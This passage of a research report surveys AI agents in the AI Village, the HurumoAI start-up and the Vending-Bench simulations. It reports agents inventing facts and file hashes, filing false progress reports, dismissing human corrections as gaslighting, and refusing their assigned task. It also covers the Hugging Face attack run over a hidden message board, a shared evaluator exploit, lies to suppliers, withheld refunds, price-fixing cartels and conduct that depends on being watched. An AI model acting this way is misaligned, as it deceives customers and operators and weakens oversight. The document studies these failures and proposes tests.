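The simplest explanation is that the models are imitating text. People have written many groveling apologies and messages in bottles, and base models can already continue such writing. The robot's outburst includes the line "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave" from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and much of the rest parodies error messages and therapy notes. Sofroniew and colleagues take a version of this view. They describe the assistant as a character that the model plays by drawing on what it has learned about human emotion, similar to the role-play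 explanation of Claudius's blazer. They state that their findings do not imply any subjective experience.

Despairing behavior could be harmful even if it is only imitation. Desperate people in stories cut corners and give up, and a model that imitates them thoroughly may do the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found no sign of an emotional state persisting in the model's activity. The vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current passage, and the model could recover earlier emotions from the preceding text. If Gemini works the same way, which nobody has shown, its two weeks of despair came more from rereading its earlier text than from a lasting mood.

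The possibility that distress-like outputs reflect real internal states deserves attention because nobody knows how to rule it out. Soligo and colleagues write that if it is true, reducing these outputs could become a moral imperative. Jhaveri and colleagues set the moral question aside and use the term "functional welfare" for welfare-like behavior that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing. Xiao and colleagues argue that measurements of AI welfare are empty because the same training produces both the model and the signs of its welfare. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that a functional state only has to predict behavior. That may keep the concept useful for safety work, but it leaves open whether anything is suffering.

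Models' statements about themselves cannot settle whether they have feelings. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) notes that Gemini, when asked, told users that it had no feelings and that the problem was just a bug. That denial is no better evidence than "I am a disgrace", because training shaped both statements.

Because distress is easy to remove, a developer could train a model to stop expressing desperation while leaving intact whatever makes it cheat, and operators would lose a warning sign. Soligo and colleagues checked for this in Gemma and found that their training reduced the internal signs of emotion along with the visible ones, but they worry that a more capable model might learn to hide them. Jhaveri and colleagues found that only two of their five training methods clearly reduced the extra misbehavior that followed rejection,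 and both left Gemma worse at correcting errors.

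## False beliefs that spread among cooperating agents

Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken software affected its own work and, according to AI Village, led other agents in the Village to doubt their own computers. Agents that share a chat and documents can mislead one another as well as their operator.

A false belief typically spreads in four steps. One agent invents a fact, other agents accept it, they write it down, and later they treat the record as independent proof. For example, suppose an agent guesses that a library closes at noon on Fridays and says so in the group chat. A second agent moves a meeting to the morning. Both save the closing time in their memory files, and a third agent copies it into a shared schedule. A week later, an agent that wants to check the closing time finds it in three places, with no indication that all three records came from one guess.

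The Village team attributes the agents' acceptance of the false belief to sycophancy, the same tendency that made shop agents lenient. Compaction can then remove any doubts attached to the belief, as it apparently did with the warnings on o3's placeholders. Kozobarich quotes a Village agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, on this problem: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." In a group, an invented detail also spreads to agents that never saw the doubts, as the claim about Heifer International's "validation" did.

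### The 93-person contact list

In spring 2025, four agents in the Village were trying to get 100 people to an event celebrating "Resonance", a story they had written. o3 had already invented a budget, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had negotiated with a venue before finding out the venue cost $7,500. Then o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people.

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how the agents came to share a belief in the mailing list. o3 told Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, but Sonnet 3.7 misread this as an instruction to create it and made an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". An agent searching for the list could then find this file and think the data had been lost.

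All four agents spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a summary by a Claude model that may contain errors, adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A hash is a code computed from a file's contents, so the invented hashes looked like technical proof that o3 had the files.

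Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the other agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet 3.7 made a similar list that included three venues, and o3 later added some media outlets. These lists could have made the error much harder to detect, because a later session would have found real addresses under the imaginary list's name and no sign that these people had never signed up.

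The search took each agent more than eight hours, according to the Village team. The agents ran for only two hours a day at the time, so four days of searching would have taken nearly all their working time. They finally accepted that the list had never existed.

The agents made a related mistake about the event's sign-up form, believing that it had received responses that were then lost. Adam, the Village's director, told them that one of them had probably hallucinated this and that the others had then recorded it in their memories. Any of the agents could have checked the form, but they had been relying on one another's notes. Opus 4 opened it three days after Adam's message and found eight real sign-ups.

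None of this helped the agents reach their goal or made them look good, so it was mainly a failure of accuracy. Alarmingly, the denials had little effect for four days.

### HurumoAI

In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff started a company called HurumoAI, where all his colleagues were AI agents except for a human intern who joined for a while. Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* lists two co-founders and three other employees. They built a working app that sends an agent to watch videos on behalf of people who are about to procrastinate.

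In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff describes how an agent's invented background entered its memory. He had given Kyle Law, the chief executive agent, only a basic role as a start-up founder. When he asked about its background on the phone, Kyle said that it had gone to Stanford and worked at two start-ups. This answer went into Kyle's memory, a Google document that the agent consulted before later conversations and that eventually grew to about 300 pages. Kyle then repeated the story, and each repetition reinforced it.

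Outsiders could give an agent false memories in the same way. If somebody reminded the agent Kyle of a trip they had supposedly taken together, it would claim to remember where they had eaten, and its memory would then include a relationship with that person.

An agent told to play a founder and then asked for its life story can hardly avoid making one up. False progress reports are harder to excuse, such as when agents phoned Ratliff to describe user testing that had never taken place. He estimates that about 10% of what they told him was false, based on his impression rather than a count.

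The agents also responded to one another's inventions with their own. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that after an agent called Tyler described a Saturday hike at Point Reyes, several others described hikes too. After Ratliff logged off, the agents kept planning a company outing until they had used up $30 of credits. Ratliff doesn't say whether any agent later remembered a colleague's hike as fact. HurumoAI is therefore good evidence of how an agent comes to believe its own invention, but weaker evidence that such beliefs spread.

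### The sabotage game

Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a later task in which the Village's operators gave twelve agents reason to distrust one another. The agents had to build a role-playing game together. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a virtual die, and any that rolled a one became a saboteur. A saboteur had to slip a reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. The agents could hold four meetings a day and vote out a suspect until the next day.

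GPT-5 was not a saboteur, but the other agents grew suspicious because technical problems had kept it quiet on the first day. DeepSeek-V3.2 then examined the irregular spacing in a script GPT-5 had written. It assigned the letters E and G to the spaces, got the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, and took this for a hidden signature. The string is almost worthless as evidence, because about 90% of random 14-letter strings of E and G contain "EGG". The other agents nevertheless voted GPT-5 out unanimously, and GPT-5 apologized.

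The group made the opposite mistake with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which really was a saboteur. Kozobarich says it accidentally admitted this in a routine progress update to the chat. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed at once. Sonnet 4.5 denied having revealed anything. When Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents could not find the message and began to doubt the evidence. Opus 4.5 apologized for "amplifying unverified information", though its information was correct.

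Sonnet 4.5's denial was within the rules, since a saboteur is supposed to avoid detection. The other agents' response is more worrying, because they trusted a confident contradiction more than the accurate record they had. *The Best Lack All Conviction* documents a similar response in an earlier mix-up over blogging, when Opus 4.5 disowned an accurate memory after Sonnet 4.5 contradicted it.

A game of deception among twelve agents can't show how often false beliefs spread in ordinary work. However, Opus 4.5 went along with a false belief in the blog case even though there were no saboteurs.

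### Trusting a liar and ignoring a witness

An agent can make a mistake by believing an unreliable source or dismissing a reliable one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported controlled tests of both mistakes.

The researchers tested whether agents notice a liar by having a model make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. The model relied on four scripted scouts that each reported on part of that world, such as how fast traffic was moving on one route. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The researchers did not warn the model, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better.

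The other experiment tested whether a group would listen to an agent that knew something the others didn't. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. All four knew facts that favored the worse option, but the facts that would have changed the decision were each known to only one agent. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of them, and groups of other models in only 17 to 36%.

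Most of these groups did worse than random guessing, which would have been right half the time. The models could solve the problem, since a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups failed because the agent with the decisive fact did not mention it, did not press it or could not persuade the others. Anthropic points out that human groups have the same weakness.

Making agents more suspicious might have ended the search for the contact list sooner, but it could also make a group more likely to dismiss the one member with the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that trust has to depend on who is speaking and what they could know. For example, when the Village's director told the agents that no sign-up responses had been lost, they should have trusted him more than a note that one agent had copied from another.

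Kozobarich also describes an experiment on what its researchers call the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. Agents joined group discussions where other agents gave persuasive but false evidence about verifiable facts. When the researchers tested the agents later, the agents had adopted the false claims as memories. This is the closest match to the Village's problem because it tested whether false beliefs lasted after the discussion. However, Kozobarich gives no figures, so it is unclear how often the agents changed their minds or how strong the false evidence had to be.

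### Agreement between copies

Agents can agree without influencing one another. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them named their branch (a separate line of work on shared code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

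When agents are alike, a second opinion is less useful. If four reviewers each miss a certain error one time in ten, independently of one another, all four will miss it only once in 10,000 cases. If the reviewers are copies that miss the same errors, all four will miss it one time in ten, and their approvals will look the same to the operator as four independent ones.

Agents that rely on the same source can also mistake their agreement for extra confirmation. Kozobarich describes a case from Agents of Chaos in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. Both relied on the same sign of a person's identity, which an impostor might have compromised, yet they treated their agreement as further evidence. If the sign had been false, both would have been wrong and just as confident.

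Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than its test agents, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. That should make identical mistakes less common, but it won't stop a false belief from spreading through a shared chat. The agents that searched for the contact list, for example, came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### When the group overrules a human

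A false belief shared by agents is only an accuracy problem as long as their operator can correct it. It becomes relevant to alignment when the agents treat the operator's correction as one more claim they can outvote.

Kozobarich reports a case from the Village in which agents hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents interpreted this as gaslighting. Their logs contained a search for the document and a discussion of it, but this proved only that they had looked for it. A Claude Opus 4.5 agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements", and called the incident formative.

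The history may have done more harm than the lost day. An agent that reads it is told that its predecessors admirably resisted a false denial from the authorities. Kozobarich does not date the incident or describe the document, so the history might even be a retelling of the contact-list search, which ended with the agents accepting that they had been wrong.

During the sabotage game, the agents voted out a colleague called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, a member of staff confirmed that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The rules arguably allowed them to keep the vote, but the memory entry contradicted what staff had just told them.

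Kozobarich does not suggest that the agents in either of these Village cases doubted who was speaking. Such doubt is sometimes warranted, because people can falsely claim to speak for the operator, as the forged board documents at the *Wall Street Journal* showed. She also reports that the Village agents usually accept human corrections without trouble. In these cases they were disputing facts rather than disobeying an order to stop, but one could lead to the other, for example if an operator halted a campaign because its central claim was false and the agents remembered the claim as proven.

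### Citing peers to justify a forbidden act

An agent can also use other agents' behavior as an excuse for doing something it has no permission to do. The best-known example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* summarizes what OpenAI's researchers revealed about it at a security conference in August. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up a hidden message board using filenames in a software package system they had broken into. They shared attack methods there and called themselves a "swarm". In its chain of thought, one agent reasoned that it should continue the attack and gave "peers doing it" as a reason.

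That remark doesn't prove that the agent would have stopped on its own. Anderson thinks an agent probably wouldn't have found the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If so, its peers may only have given it a justification for what it was already doing. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring for these tests and used models with weaker refusals. In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, Rao warns that the people interpreting the attack, like the agents, may be drawn to a story that goes beyond the evidence.

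Researchers could test the influence of peers directly by starting copies of one agent at the same point in a simulated attack and varying only the message board. Some copies would read that their peers were continuing, some would read that their peers had stopped, and some would find the board empty. If all three groups continued the attack equally often, the remark was just an excuse.

OpenAI believes the cause is partly that models are trained to work as subagents, which take assignments from a coordinating agent. An agent trained to accept tasks from other agents may also accept one that its operator would forbid. Anderson has so far found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack.

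Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that one agent in a group of mathematics agents at Google DeepMind found a way to exploit the system that evaluated their work. The set-up published the source file of every successful submission in a shared library, so the exploit spread automatically. Later, the agents also passed it on in messages. Some were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Other agents then challenged the cheating without outside prompting.

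The library had spread a successful example rather than a false belief, because the exploit worked. Rivals that followed the rules were at a disadvantage. The agents had a private channel for reporting grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

### When groups catch errors

The sabotage game also shows that groups of agents can find real wrongdoing. The agents caught four of the six saboteurs Tekofsky names, and wrote programs that scanned new code for words related to eggs. Whenever a saboteur used a word that the programs missed, the agents added it to the scan. Opus 4.6 got past the scanners only by drawing an egg-like shape instead of using text. Some catches were easy, however, since Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat.

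Sharing information also raised scores when the Village's agents competed to play as many games as they could. Agents announced which games they were beating, others switched to those games, and the switchers scored higher than they would have by playing alone. The Village team bases this on a repeat of the contest without the shared chat, in which the agents stuck with whatever game they had tried first. Most of the team's findings lack such a comparison. An announcement could be false, as Claude Opus 4.1's claim about Mahjong was, but an agent that followed it could at least check it against its own score.

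The benefits don't seem to extend to every task. In a few other trials, the team gave a Village goal to a single agent, and it typically did about as well as the whole group.

Cooperation was more clearly useful when Anthropic had agents search for security flaws. It gave 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to review one another's findings, while a separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. The group found 266 flaws. In the parts of the code that had also been searched by agents working separately, the two approaches were about equally productive for the same amount of computing, but only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. An agent that missed a flaw did not undermine the others' work, and a false finding still had to pass the final check.

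While writing a handbook, a group of Village agents came to believe that only administrators could turn on GitHub Pages, a service for publishing websites, and this belief became part of their shared documents. AI Digest reports that Opus 4.6 discovered it was wrong. When a staff member confirmed that a project's creator could turn the service on, Opus 4.6 immediately published the handbook. It then spent several hours correcting the mistake in 18 files, including a glossary entry and a crisis plan based on it.

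This correction was easier to accept than the one about the imaginary document, because Opus 4.6 could turn on the service and see the website appear. Agents that search for a document and find nothing cannot tell whether it never existed or somebody deleted it.

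## Simulated businesses compared with real shops

Andon Labs also tests models in long simulations, in which software generates the customers, suppliers and money. A simulation can cover months of business in a few hours, and researchers can repeat it from the same starting point, which they can't do with a real shop. Early agents broke down badly, and one reported a $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. More recent agents have lied to suppliers, refused refunds and fixed prices with competitors. This is puzzling because the agents in real shops had the opposite fault and gave their customers far too much.

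### The first benchmark and its meltdowns

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent looked up wholesalers with a search engine and ordered from them by email. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using information about the real companies. The goods arrived a few days later, and the agent told a second agent, standing in for a human worker, to stock the machine. A formula calculated each day's sales from prices, product range, weather, season and day of the week.

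A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, including cash and unsold stock at wholesale price. Each model had five runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218. A person who had never seen the task made $844 in a single five-hour attempt. But Sonnet's results varied widely, and its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

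In its shortest run, Sonnet treated its first order as delivered although it had not arrived, so the second agent found nothing to put in the machine. Sonnet also got the rules wrong, concluding that it would fail after ten days without sales. It looked for a support team that did not exist, declared the business closed, and then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account. It wrote to the FBI's cybercrime division about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the scaffold prompted it to continue its mission, it refused, saying that the business was dead and only law enforcement could deal with it now. Sonnet still had most of its money and could have started selling at any time.

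Other models failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had charged it without sending the goods, which had arrived after it last checked. It sent the supplier daily demands, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second, and threatened "total nuclear legal intervention". An agent running o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

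Most of these breakdowns started when an agent assumed that its order had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date, which it had been given by email. The goods sometimes came later that day, but the agent treated the missing stock as a crisis when it only had to wait for the next email or check again in the afternoon. One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. It had given up and was telling a story about its own despair when it noticed the date on an old delivery email, realized what had happened and went back to selling.

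Sonnet's worst run was a distress loop. The original mistake was incompetence, since it didn't benefit the agent. The agents' reactions are more relevant to alignment. Haiku threatened a supplier that had done nothing wrong, and Sonnet rejected its assignment because of a belief it could have checked.

### Whether full memory caused the breakdowns

A full memory does not appear to explain why the agents stopped selling. In most runs the agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's memory filled up with the average day on which it stopped selling. If full memory were the cause, models whose memory filled later should have kept selling for longer. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after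 its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before.

In another test, GPT-4o mini agents with more memory did worse than those with less. Forgetting therefore can't be the main problem, unless the extra text confuses the agents.

Backlund and Petersson cautiously conclude that a growing input can't fully explain why performance got worse, and nine averages would not support a much stronger conclusion. Their timing argument is stronger against long inputs as the cause than against forgetting, because an agent starts to lose its early history only once its memory is full. An agent that fails 51 days after that may well be missing something it once knew. But the typical breakdown can be explained without forgetting, because the agent misread an email it had received only days before.

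### A harder test with competitors

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 starting balance and the $2 daily fee but runs for a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Andon Labs made the simulation harsher based on its experience with real machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to them, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the published scores are usually averages of five runs.

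The system prompt tells the agent to "maximize profits and your bank account balance." It also states that the agent will be "judged solely" on its final balance and will get no help from the company that owns the machine.

In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each gets its own score. An agent can raise its balance by running a better business, by undercutting its rivals or by agreeing with them to charge more. Solo and Arena balances are not comparable because a solo agent has no rivals to take its customers.

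Researchers have built similar tests of online stores and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, notes that a final outcome alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded. This is a particular problem when misconduct raises the score. An agent that bargains $300 off its orders gets the same score as one that ignores $300 of valid refund requests, so an evaluator has to read the record of what each agent did. Andon Labs has done this for a series of models and published examples.

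### Refunds, invented quotes and cartels

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 on its own, partly by withholding refunds. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes at the end of the year and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. Andon Labs later described the Claude models of this period as lying about paying refunds. This is worse than refusing them, because a customer who expects the money will stop asking.

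Opus 4.6 also told a supplier that it was a loyal customer, buying more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had ordered from competitors, and the false claim helped it get a 40% discount. According to the business magazine Inc., in its next email to a supplier that had offered discounts, Opus 4.6 wrote that other distributors were quoting $0.50 to $0.80 for chips, but no distributor had given it such a quote.

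In the Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and organized a cartel, an agreement among competitors to keep prices up. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that Opus 4.6 congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, then denied this several simulated months later. When rivals ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup. The markup is hardly misconduct, because businesses ordinarily charge more when goods are scarce.

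The other items are harder to excuse. Unlike a shopkeeping agent that gives away a PlayStation, Opus 4.6 was pursuing its assigned goal, but it crossed an obvious limit. A company that asks for the highest possible profit doesn't normally mean that its manager should break competition law, which could get the company fined.

### A milder model that earned less

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found no deception or attempts to control rivals by Claude Opus 4.8, unlike the lab's earlier findings for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still engaged in some price-fixing. In one run, it considered whether it could "get reported for" collusion, decided that the rules did not forbid it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they left the agreement.

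Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times more money to fraudulent suppliers, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted prices about twice as high. Andon Labs suspects that frequent compaction accounts for part of the drop in earnings. Because misconduct and profit fell together, the improvement in conduct is harder to interpret. An agent that hardly negotiates has fewer chances to invent a competitor's quote. A change in what Anthropic's training rewarded could also have caused both declines, but the vending results alone can't establish that.

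When Opus 4.8 turned down collusion, it tended to cite the risk of punishment, whereas models before Opus 4.6 had often cited ethics. This is not very reassuring, because an agent that behaves well to avoid punishment may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks later, describes a partial relapse. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only agent that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a lower quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

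In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. Fable 5 also wrote about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's, so the number of emails can't fully explain the gap.

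Fable 5 wrote as if it knew that it was doing something wrong. It ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The lab speculates that Fable 5 avoided whatever was easiest to detect, rather than whatever did the most harm. That is possible, but fraud is also more clear-cut than price-fixing, and an agent might learn to refuse clear-cut offences without thinking about detection.

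None of this made Fable 5 rich. It earned less than Opus 4.7 alone and finished last in the Arena.

### Opus 5 and the models of September 2026

Claude Opus 5 made more money on its own than any earlier model. Its Arena result was less impressive. In a round on July 24 it came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished a distant third with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both present Opus 5's solo average as a result of the competition, so that it appears to have won by a wide margin. The final balances in the two kinds of test were:

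| Model | Alone, average | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000, second of three in July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400, first of three in July |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530, first of three in September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930, third of three in September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094, second of three in September |

The agents in the July round knew that their rivals were AI agents but not which models they were, because the agents had human pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals. Breaking a cartel agreement let the simulated customers pay less, so the broken agreements are better evidence that other businesses can't rely on Opus 5's word than that it harms customers. TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids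 and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Anthropic released Opus 5 on the day of that round. Its safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". TechFeed adds that Anthropic described the model's rate of deceptive behavior as the lowest among its recent models. These statements don't strictly contradict the vending results. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 had already invented quotes and formed cartels, so the behavior wasn't new, and a model can deceive less on average across many tests while deceiving a lot in one that rewards deception. Still, a shopkeeper choosing a model would learn more from the vending results.

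In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either, but all three models lied to suppliers.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the agent's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. This excludes most confabulation. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were what its last distributor had charged "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks. In another run, it paid $1.35 per soda, asked for $1.00 and was refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already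 paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the price.

Every price on the list was lowered by a fifth, which a random mistake would not have done. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote a standing policy in its notes to keep quiet when a supplier sent the same shipment twice. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. It was the first GPT model the lab had seen lie to suppliers.

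GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo balance so far, $15,515, and according to Andon Labs it never lied. A prompt that rewards only money may encourage a model to lie, but Astra made more than any of the models that did, so an agent doesn't have to deceive anyone to do well at this task.

### Truces between agents with incompatible tasks

Agents with conflicting interests sometimes make a truce instead of trying to win. In its August 2026 study of whether agents notice a liar, Anthropic also put three agents on one server and gave them tasks that could not all succeed. It ran 120 episodes for each model, and 98% of Claude Mythos 5's episodes ended in a truce.

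The truce over the server resembles a cartel in the Arena, since both are agreements to stop competing. Ending a fight over a server spares the agents' operators a lot of damage, but vending machines that stop competing on price charge their customers more. The experiment therefore shows that agents can settle a conflict, but gives little evidence about whether they will treat outsiders fairly when they do. The agents also had no bank balance to maximize, so the experiment can't show what Mythos 5 would do when a truce would lose it money.

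### Why the simulated agents were harsher

The office shop's agents handed out discounts, Claudius gave away a fish, and refunds tripled under a manager whom Anthropic had appointed to stop such leniency. Andon Labs' simulated shopkeepers, however, refused refunds as a matter of policy. Refunds are the fairest point of comparison because both kinds of agent had to decide whether to give them. Claudius did not fix prices, but that is a poor point of comparison because it had no rival vending agents to conspire with.

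Much of the contrast comes from comparing different models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 ran the office shop, while the harsh conduct in Andon Labs' simulations began with Opus 4.6. Futurism compared Opus 4.6's $8,000 in a simulation with older models' losses in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom.

Sonnet 4.5 is the most useful case because it is the one model with a record in both settings. In a simulation, it rejected collusion because "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". In the *Journal*'s newsroom, it accepted forged board documents and gave everything away. It was well-meaning in both, and in the newsroom its good intentions made it easy to exploit. None of the ruthless models has a comparable record in a real shop. Luna was running Andon Market on Opus 4.8 in August 2026, but Opus 4.8 was the mildest of the recent Claude models and the one that scammers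 defrauded in simulation.

The reason for the change between generations is less clear. Andon Labs believes that models become inclined to misbehave if their training environment rewards it. Greater skill could also matter, since an agent has to keep track of prices for weeks before it can invent a convincing price history. But skill alone doesn't make an agent ruthless, as GPT-6 Astra's record shows. Some early agents were also already harsh. Haiku threatened to destroy its supplier in 2025, though it believed the supplier had cheated it.

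The real and simulated businesses had similar prompts. Anthropic told Claudius that its task was to "generate profits" by stocking the machine with popular products, and the prompt for Vending-Bench 2 contains the same sentence. The simulation adds a deadline and the warning about being judged on the balance alone. Those additions probably affect behavior, because they imply that goodwill, honesty and next year's customers don't matter. But they can't explain the difference in behavior on their own, since GPT-5.5 worked under the same kind of instruction without making up quotes, and Andon Labs' real agents gave discounts even after the company had explicitly told them not to.

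Recent models also often recognize that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". If such reasoning causes the misconduct, the same model might treat real customers decently. But awareness of the simulation can also discourage misconduct, as when Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it. Fable 5's remark may also be an excuse for something it would have done anyway. It had first rejected price-fixing even in a simulation, then found an excuse for it. And a model that misbehaves only in simulations would still have to tell them from reality, which Gemini 3 Pro failed to do in the AI Village.

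Human customers put far more pressure on an agent than simulated ones. Reporters and employees kept returning to Claudius with new arguments, whereas a simulated customer writes in with a complaint. Refusing a refund also has fewer consequences in the simulation. In an office shop, colleagues who were denied refunds would soon complain on Slack. Andon Labs lists the season, the weather, the day of the week and prices as influences on sales, but not a reputation for cheating customers. If a bad reputation doesn't reduce simulated sales, withholding refunds increases the agent's profit.

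The operators also supervised the real shops much more closely, reading messages and able to overrule the agents. They would probably have stopped a policy of hiding duplicate shipments soon after finding it in the notes. This oversight could make the agents look better behaved in the published record than they are inclined to be, and it might also restrain them if they expect somebody to look. It doesn't explain why the agents were so generous, since their operators wanted them to stop giving things away.

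The change of models and the pressure from human customers best explain why agents were soft in the shops and hard in the simulations, without assuming that one model behaves in two opposite ways. The most important open question is whether awareness of the simulation affected the agents' behavior, because the answer determines whether an operator should expect Opus 5 to invent quotes and withhold refunds in a real business.

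### Tests that would separate the causes

The evidence lacks a comparison of the same model in both settings. Andon Labs could have Opus 5 run an office vending machine with Claudius's prompt and tools, and test Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 on the current version of Vending-Bench. If Opus 5 refused its colleagues' reasonable refund requests and the older models granted simulated customers' requests, the model's generation would be the main cause of the difference in behavior. If Opus 5 became generous once it had colleagues, the setting would matter more.

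Researchers could run a cheaper test using the records from the *Journal*. They could give many copies of Opus 5 the Slack history up to the moment when a reporter presented the forged board documents, then count how many cut the prices to zero. This would show only the agent's next step, since the reporters' later messages responded to what Claudius actually did. But it would keep the human pressure the same and change only the model.

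The wording of the prompt is easy to vary in simulation. Researchers could tell one group of copies that they will be judged solely on their balance, and another that they should make a profit while dealing honestly with customers and suppliers. A third group could get the first prompt in a simulation where cheated customers stop buying. If refunds went up only in the third group, the agents had been responding to incentives, and those incentives would exist in a real shop without any change to the model.

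An agent's awareness that it is in a simulation is harder to manipulate, because the agent may not believe it when told that the money is real. Making the statement true would help. Andon Labs could mix a few real purchases and refund requests, with the buyers' consent, into a year of simulated ones, and tell only one of two groups of agents. If an agent refrains from mistreating people only when somebody might actually lose money, being told should make it treat everybody better, because it couldn't know which customers were real.

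The effect of supervision needs a separate test, because an agent may avoid misconduct out of concern for customers or because it expects to be caught. Researchers could also tell half of the informed agents that a manager reads every email. If honesty improved only in that half, the agents' good conduct would depend on whether they expected to be watched. This outcome is plausible given Opus 4.8's reasoning about being reported, and it would be a problem for anyone who plans to leave an agent alone with a shop for a year.

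## How memory and tools contribute to misbehavior

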